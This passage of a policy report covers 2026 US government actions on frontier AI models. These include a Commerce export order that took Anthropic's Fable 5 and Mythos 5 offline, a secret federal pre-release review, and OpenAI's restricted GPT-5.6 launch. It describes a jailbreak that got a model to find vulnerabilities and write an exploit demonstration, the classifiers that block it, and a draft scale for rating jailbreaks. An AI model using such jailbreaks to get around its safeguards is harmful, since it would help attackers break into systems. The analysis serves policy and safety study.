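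The lawsuits, however, made a lot of information public. The government filed its whole administrative record on the open docket, including three months of emails between Amodei and Michael. Outsiders learned from the California case what Anthropic had allowed the military to do, how the Pentagon tests a model and how little a developer can see afterwards. Most of this came out only because somebody sued, as happened with the family viewing hour.

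## The export licence order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order forced both models off the market while Anthropic was still in court against the Pentagon. Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier, but this was a licence requirement in the full legal sense. It lasted 18 days, and Commerce dropped it only after Anthropic made promises about security, future releases and reporting.

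Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, which has more and stronger safeguards, was on general sale. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work.

### From a telephone call to an order

The events leading to the order began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak* in Fable, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI*. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried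 about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. Anthropic kept them running, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei rang Lutnick after realising the letter would in effect force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The models were offline by 10 p.m.

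Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions about his evidence and legal authority. Meanwhile, according to a US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate, and the company made more.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. His letter also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, but he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and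 Fable went back on sale the next day.

### How one letter reached every user

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations. It usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list. It can also send an *"is informed" letter*, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

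Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, including allies. The law firm Mayer Brown called that reach unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

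The order also applied inside the United States because of a rule on *deemed exports*. BIS treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has exported the code to India. The rule exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

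Americans could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic could have applied for individual licences through a government website. This was impractical for a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

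The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce can impose a licence requirement without them by sending an "is informed" letter. House members had already questioned this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, because the statute behind the power over emerging technologies describes an interagency process with public notice.

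### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers disagreed about what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, set out three candidates:

- **The weights.** They fit the legal definition of technology best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
- **The model's answers.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer.
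- **Access to the running model.** This is what the letter restricted, and it has the weakest support in earlier practice.

Mayer Brown noted that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not in itself an export, and that those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought BIS did not already have that power.

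Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to Fable with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but exempts object code, the version a computer runs. The exemption applies even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. Someone who types questions into Fable receives even less of the underlying technology than someone who receives object code. Commerce's best reply is *distillation*, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

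Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic had gone to court over the Pentagon's designation, but it negotiated over this order. It may have done so because negotiating was faster. The two courts in the Pentagon dispute took about six months to reach final rulings, and a company loses customers every day its flagship model is unavailable.

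### Published material and open weights

Export rules don't cover most of what a developer publishes. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once the public can get it and share it without restriction, and posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers manuscripts that researchers submit to journals or open conferences for publication. Commerce therefore could not have used these regulations to make Anthropic take down an ordinary system card or research paper.

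The same exclusion probably covers *open weights*, which a developer posts for anyone to download and share. A developer that limits who may get or share the weights might not qualify. Officials can narrow the exclusion when they think a published file is dangerous enough, as they have for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a gun. As of August 2026 they had not done so for model weights.

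The order gives developers an incentive to publish their weights, because the more cautious way to release a dangerous model is also the one most exposed to an export order. Commerce could stop Fable within hours because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and could switch the model off. If Anthropic had published them, it could not have recalled the copies, and users could have tried to remove the safeguards. Forrest (2026) similarly warned in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that action after release may fail against an open model. Some companies used the order to promote alternatives. Lawfare reported that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to consider open weights.

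Fable might have counted as published. Commerce assumed that letting people use a model releases it, and Anthropic let almost anyone willing to subscribe use Fable. If use does not release a model, there was no export to license. Commerce could answer that Fable was never available without restriction, because Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries. The argument could not have applied to Mythos 5, which was limited to a short list of approved users.

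### The *Bernstein* precedent

The exclusion protects material that is already public. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* concerned material that had not yet been published. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to release a paper about Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code and instructions in plain English. Export rules required him to get a licence before publishing the code.

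A federal trial court ruled for Bernstein in 1997, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority treated source code as a form of speech and the export rules as a system of licensing before publication. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the rules failed because they gave officials boundless discretion and lacked safeguards such as prompt decisions and judicial review.

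The appeals decision has little force as precedent because the full court voted that September to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). That leaves the trial court's 1997 ruling, which other courts need not follow, though MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)* still calls it the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment.

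*Bernstein* would matter most if officials tried to stop a developer from posting weights. A judge who found it persuasive would probably ask, as the House members asked Lutnick, what criteria officials would use to grant a licence or lift the requirement. But programmers read source code to learn how a method works, and nobody reads billions of numbers that way, so a court might decide that weights are not speech. The case helps Anthropic less with Fable, because the company was selling access to a service and had no plan to publish the code or weights.

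### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made most of the government's public case. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In a post that Reece (2026) quoted, he said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and denied that the Pentagon dispute was the reason.

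In his letter, Lutnick instead cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he offered no facts to support it. Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm Jassy's role.

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report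 at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. More than 80 security specialists signed a letter asking Lutnick to reverse the order, and the number rose to nearly 150 within days.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison. In public, officials insisted that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities but gave no example that a weaker model could not match. The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers achieved, and officials may have worried about what a more determined attacker could do with the same jailbreak. Anthropic answered that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

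Anthropic reported that CAISI, the government's own tester, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong", but the official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had rejected the first fixes. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but still failed to block this technique.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic's post of 30 June lists its commitments to the government. Anthropic describes them as a mix of existing work and new proposals but doesn't mark which is which. The table sorts them, along with the new classifier and severity scale, and compares them with the three conditions in Lutnick's letter of the same day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to these conditions, which were to detect and address security risks, to work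 with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

| Measure | Older practice | New in June 2026 | Formal condition in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the reported technique | Fable already had classifiers | A classifier trained on this technique | Broadly, as part of addressing security risks |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary since 2024 | Expanded early access to models and safeguards | Probably, as part of the protocols |
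| Notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse | Unclear | A promise to notify officials quickly | Yes for malicious activity, unclear for jailbreaks |
| Reports on attackers' use of Claude | Anthropic published them | Officials receive them before publication | Not mentioned |
| Staff and computing power for government tests | Some joint work | Dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power | Not mentioned |
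| Scale for rating jailbreaks | None | A draft written with other companies | Not mentioned |

The only item users would notice is the new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many probably innocent requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. After the order, it accepted still more false alarms to stop something that, by its own account, weaker models could do anyway. Its response resembled that of the radio stations that dropped artists to be safe, though Anthropic knew which behaviour officials objected to.

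Early testing mostly continues an older practice. The US government had tested Fable before its release, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. Anthropic promised testers more access and help from its staff, but no minimum number of days. The promise covers only models that "materially advance" abilities relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not say who decides which models qualify.

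Anthropic's reporting promises don't quite match the letter. Anthropic would tell officials about a significant jailbreak even if a friendly researcher found it, while Lutnick's condition covers malicious activity, which may not involve a jailbreak. Reports under both are confidential, so the public may learn nothing from them. Anthropic also agreed to send officials its threat reports before publishing them. The agreement gives them no right to approve or change the text, but they will be able to ask for changes, and readers would not know if they did.

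Lutnick's demands seem to have grown during the talks. On 26 June he recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models under the order. Four days later the promise also covered future models. He could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for that decision and offered no notice or appeal. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) pointed out that the exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Anthropic therefore needs no licence but must still meet conditions. Because it can't be sure which promises count, it has a reason to treat all of them as binding, including those the letter leaves out.

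### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and its partners, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Google, wanted an agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. In July Anthropic published a draft scale from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores on four questions:

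- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that let a model find it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

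If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would also rate at or near CJS-0, the bottom of the scale. The draft thus adopts Anthropic's position in the June dispute, that a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to measure the harm one jailbreak adds, but as widely available models improve, the same dangerous ability scores lower even though attackers can do more damage than before. Assessors may never lower a rating but may raise it if the formula seems to understate the risk, which helps only if they use that discretion. The scale does not bind officials, so it would not have stopped Lutnick, but it would have given both sides a common measure to argue over on 12 June.

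### Leverage or security

Several facts support the view that the order was political leverage. It came less than four months after the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from defense contractors, and Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right. Officials had no reported plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing or pausing the model, which sounds more like a complaint about the company's attitude than about its software. The order also shut out Canadians, which was unnecessary if the target was Chinese or Russian intelligence.

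Other evidence points to a real security concern. Anthropic had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and Amazon had little reason to invent a problem, having invested at least $13 billion in the company. Mayer Brown, despite its legal doubts, thought the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. According to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. It had lost trust in Anthropic after the company added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 Mythos users, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Some reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such links. Anthropic cut off a global telecoms company when officials asked it to.

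Later events also count against the idea that officials planned to punish Anthropic. They dropped the order after technical changes, and none of the reported conditions concerned the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". OpenAI, which had no such dispute, limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch.

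Officials probably did fear the model, and their distrust of Anthropic probably made them quicker to act and less willing to accept its explanations. The order also gave Commerce leverage to obtain promises about future models that it had no clear legal power to demand. The government's position is weakest on the scale of its response, because officials could have asked for the new classifier and allowed a few days to build it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed a lack of proportionate remedies, which left officials with emergency export controls and private pressure.

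### What the order teaches other developers

Developers could draw opposite lessons about disclosure from these events. If the source who complained of a "lack of seriousness" was right, Commerce punished Anthropic for refusing to act, and a developer that reports a jailbreak and fixes it at once should be safe. The chance of losing permission after disclosure (q in the earlier arithmetic) would then be low. If Anthropic was right that a minor flaw was enough to trigger the order, q is high, and the resulting loss (L) can include a company's best product.

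Whether developers choose to disclose jailbreaks in public models may hardly matter, because they cannot expect to hide them. Jassy told the White House about this one two days after Fable went on sale. The incentive to stay silent is stronger for failures that only the developer can see, such as an accident during internal testing. Kessler did little to reassure companies in July. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not.

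Anthropic remained willing to criticise the process, but its tone softened. On 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the order did not meet its principles of a transparent and fair process. On 30 June it described a "constructive resolution" and called for strong rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Relief at getting the models back could explain the change, as could Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, identified as a reason to avoid open hostility with the administration.

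The order may also affect what developers let defenders do with their models. Alex Stamos, who organised the security specialists' letter, told Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that officials had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Anthropic's draft rules for Fable are less restrictive than that and still let users fix known flaws and analyse malware. But they block most professional penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems, until Anthropic can tell which users have permission.

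## The unpublished federal review of new models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the Commerce Department imposed its export order on Anthropic, told officials to design a voluntary review of new models. The administration finished the rules by August 2026 and has refused to publish them. The best-documented case, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, came while officials were still writing the rules.

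### What the order sets up

Under the White House's 2 June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials. The decision is based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so outsiders don't know the tests or the threshold. Other dangers don't count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be reviewed. The EU's code, by contrast, requires signatories to examine both risks.

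The order describes a framework through which a developer could ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose *trusted partners* that receive the model early. The partners should help strengthen critical infrastructure. For instance, a power company could use the model to find flaws in its own software before attackers do.

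Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners, though many news reports describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have the model to themselves. For example, a developer could give officials access on 1 September and release the model to partners on 1 October without having a date for selling it to anyone else.

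Some officials had wanted a more extensive review. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that the original draft gave the government up to 90 days. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, officials had also publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", which would have meant something like the approval of new drugs. Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed text otherwise differed little from a draft that leaked on 22 May.

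The clause that denies any mandatory licence only prevents officials from treating this section of the order as authority for a licensing scheme. They can still use powers they hold under other laws, as Commerce did with export controls on 12 June. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue officials for ignoring the clause.

The review was in addition to voluntary testing by CAISI, which in May 2026 added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, cited this testing as proof that the administration could protect the public without coercive powers, which officials might use to hold models "hostage for political concessions".

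The order gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a supporting role. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticised this and said CAISI should lead the evaluations. The choice of lead agency also affects what the public learns, because NIST has published evaluations of models, while an intelligence agency running a classified benchmark can publish very little.

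### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. On 24 June Altman discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. By the next day two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners.

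Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that they would treat any model that capable the same way.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI had realised it might need to stagger its planned open launch, but had not expected the government to approve customers one by one.

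| | OpenAI's plan | 26 June to 8 July | From 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use GPT-5.6 | The public, possibly in stages | About 20 companies | The public |
| Who decided on customers | OpenAI | OpenAI, with the government's approval | OpenAI |
| Government testing | Before launch | Continued during the preview | No further stage reported |

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI only notified officials. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers needed the government's permission first. Nobody outside could check which account was right, because the list was secret and there was no way to apply to join it, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* pointed out.

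OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, developers, companies, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It said it was complying because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI evidently expected that refusing would make the wide release slower or less certain.

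In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 fell short of the most dangerous level in its safety framework, because the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that such tests cannot capture every way people may use a model, and cited that uncertainty as another reason for a phased release. So OpenAI probably had some worries of its own, though Altman's "bad news" post makes it hard to believe that it would have started with only 20 customers without the request.

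CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, which followed the next day. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company. But Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership.

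Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not name any, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes made GPT-5.6 safer, were worth a delay, or had anything to do with hacking. Anthropic, by contrast, had told its users about Fable's new classifier.

The federal review accounts for only part of the testing that GPT-5.6 received. Before the preview, OpenAI ran automated searches for ways past its safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip, and hired outside experts to attack the safeguards. The review added another round of tests and an unknown number of changes. It also delayed some publication. OpenAI released a system card with the preview but held back its expanded evaluation results until the broad launch.

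Even a 13-day delay matters, according to Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration for a time. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that a developer has to recover a new model's costs in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of waiting leaves it less time to do so. If that period lasts four months, a 13-day delay uses up about a tenth of it. An official who wants something from a developer can therefore put pressure on it by taking longer to finish the tests, without refusing anything.

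### The seven-page framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the framework. A White House official told Semafor that they met the deadline. On 4 August, they briefed companies in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended. The White House had no plans to show the document to anyone else.

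Accounts differ on who saw the rules before the briefing. Semafor's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen any details. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that the White House had already sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In either case, the largest developers learned the rules first. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left out open-source developers.

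A company that officials did not brief has to decide whether to volunteer for the review without being able to read its terms. For example, a start-up that has trained a model unusually good at finding software flaws doesn't know the threshold, so it cannot tell whether the model is covered without asking the government. It also doesn't know what it would be agreeing to if the model were covered. It could release the model without asking, but the June export order showed that officials have other ways to intervene.

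In a letter on 9 September, 28 advocacy groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but warned that sharing the rules only with the biggest companies could entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It also sought the names of the participants and the legal basis for the review. The first response, in mid-September, was 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The pages revealed little beyond the involvement of the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology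 officer, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the request, but it still declined to produce the key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It did have to list what it was withholding. The list, dated 30 October, covers 30 records with a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

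- The framework itself, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, also runs to seven pages. The government cites it as the record that covers the legal authority for the review.
- The other 28 records are emails, and one letter from Commerce, that told AI developers which trusted partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before release. They date from 25 June to 17 September.

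The earliest of the 28 messages was sent the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and five weeks before officials finished the framework. If it concerned GPT-5.6, as the timing suggests, officials were clearing individual customers before they had written down how the process would work. The description of these messages also supports reports that the government approved OpenAI's partners, and is less consistent with OpenAI's milder account.

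The only record on legal authority is a draft order, so the government apparently found no separate legal opinion that fit the request. Critics may take this as a sign that the review has no legal basis. Officials could reply that they need no special authority to ask for something a company is free to refuse, which is sound as long as companies really can refuse.

A seven-page document cannot contain much detail, unless it refers to longer classified ones. It may well let officials decide how long a review lasts and on what grounds to extend it. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep the records secret.

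### Is it a licensing system?

The White House's case for secrecy rests mainly on national security. In its October letter, the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage" and that the partner lists came from the developers' confidential customer lists. Some of this is persuasive, because anyone who knew exactly which hacking tasks the benchmark contains could train a model to fail them, and attackers could use a public list of trusted partners to identify companies that had not yet checked their systems with the newest model.

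In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepted that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she pointed out that export rules have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds. For example, officials published the key length at which encryption software became subject to control, so a company could work out its obligations without knowing how the government broke codes. She wanted similar public thresholds for AI, so that a developer could predict before the end of a training run whether its model would face review.

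De Mooy also proposed that, once the 30 days run out, the developer should be free to release the model unless officials name a legal power to stop it and explain their reasons in writing. At present, a developer still waiting on day 31 may not know whether officials have found a danger, are short of staff or want a concession. She found no published criteria for choosing partners and no way for a developer to appeal.

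These arguments are about procedure, and officials could address most of them without revealing any test questions. The secrecy therefore seems broader than the security argument can justify. An attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing the maximum length of a review or which office hears appeals.

Ball went further and called the order an involuntary licensing system for frontier models. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. That was plainly true when he wrote it on 26 June. Officials have since written a framework, so they and the companies they briefed may now know the requirements, but everyone else still doesn't.

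Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, agrees with Ball on the label but worries more about abuse. He warns that officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, hold back a rival of a company in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model says. He has no example of any of these happening. His stronger point is that outsiders could not detect a secret demand, since even OpenAI's "many changes" remain unexplained. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

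The White House's strongest evidence that the reviews are voluntary is the text of its own order and an official's flat statement that companies decide for themselves. No developer is known to have suffered for declining a review under the framework, but no developer of a model as capable as Mythos is known to have declined one. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

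The GPT-5.6 release fits the definition of de facto licensing well. OpenAI had planned to launch and said so, but it waited until officials were satisfied, even though no law required it to. It is less certain that the later framework fits. Altman called the Astra review "productive", and a company that finishes a review quickly and launches on the day it had intended has hardly needed permission. The clearest test would be a developer releasing a covered model without a review. If officials left the developer alone, the White House would be right that the process is voluntary.

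The label matters less to developers than the penalty they expect for staying out. Even an explicit promise not to penalize them would work only if companies that watched Commerce shut down Fable 5 believed it. A developer that volunteers for review gives officials a detailed account of its model's dangers, which might raise its chance of losing permission (q in the earlier arithmetic), but staying out may make it look as if it has something to hide.

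### Britain's testers lose access

In September 2026, a US review displaced voluntary tests by the British institute, UK AISI.

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had made the GPT-5.6 request, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and to go first "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

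Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. It was working with the government to add foreign partners. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it was following this request or a general limit on foreign users. OpenAI also declined to comment. Earlier that month, Altman had said working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important.

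The official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, UK AISI was still able to test Claude Mythos Preview in April, perhaps because American officials had finished their review earlier in that case. Nobody had published a policy that would settle the question.

The request would delay the British testers' access rather than end it, but a delay can amount to a refusal when testing has to happen before a release. If American officials take 30 days and the developer launches soon afterwards, UK AISI gets a few days or none. It can still test the model after release, but its findings can then no longer affect the decision to launch.

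The public may lose more than the developers do. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models, according to De Mooy. If an American tester replaces a British one, governments run the same number of tests but publish fewer results. A second team may also catch something the first missed, which is presumably why the two institutes tested models together in 2024.

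There is a reasonable argument for letting American officials go first. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is most dangerous to whoever runs that software, and each extra organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. But the argument is less convincing because officials cited no record of leaks at UK AISI, and testing in parallel would not have delayed American defenders.

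The White House lifted the restriction within weeks, according to reports on 11 October. That helped UK AISI but left developers without a rule for their next model. Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials had apparently imposed and lifted the restriction by private request, and they could do so again.

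### What developers reveal about government tests

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public learned that Astra had gone through the process because Altman mentioned it in an interview. The order does not require incident reports either, so if officials found a serious failure during a review, only they and the developer might know about it.

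In 2024, readers could compare Anthropic's account of a government test with NIST's. For the models of mid-2026, they mostly have to rely on the developer's account. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 disclosed the government's request and the limited preview, which was more than any rule under the order required. But it did not name CAISI, say what officials had tested or give their conclusions.

Anthropic was more specific about CAISI's verdict when Fable 5 returned, but it could choose which findings to repeat. Without a report from CAISI, nobody could resolve the difference between Anthropic's account and the less flattering one that an official gave Axios. Developers have a reason to quote favourable verdicts and leave out unfavourable ones, so the system card of a model that did badly in a government test might not mention the test.

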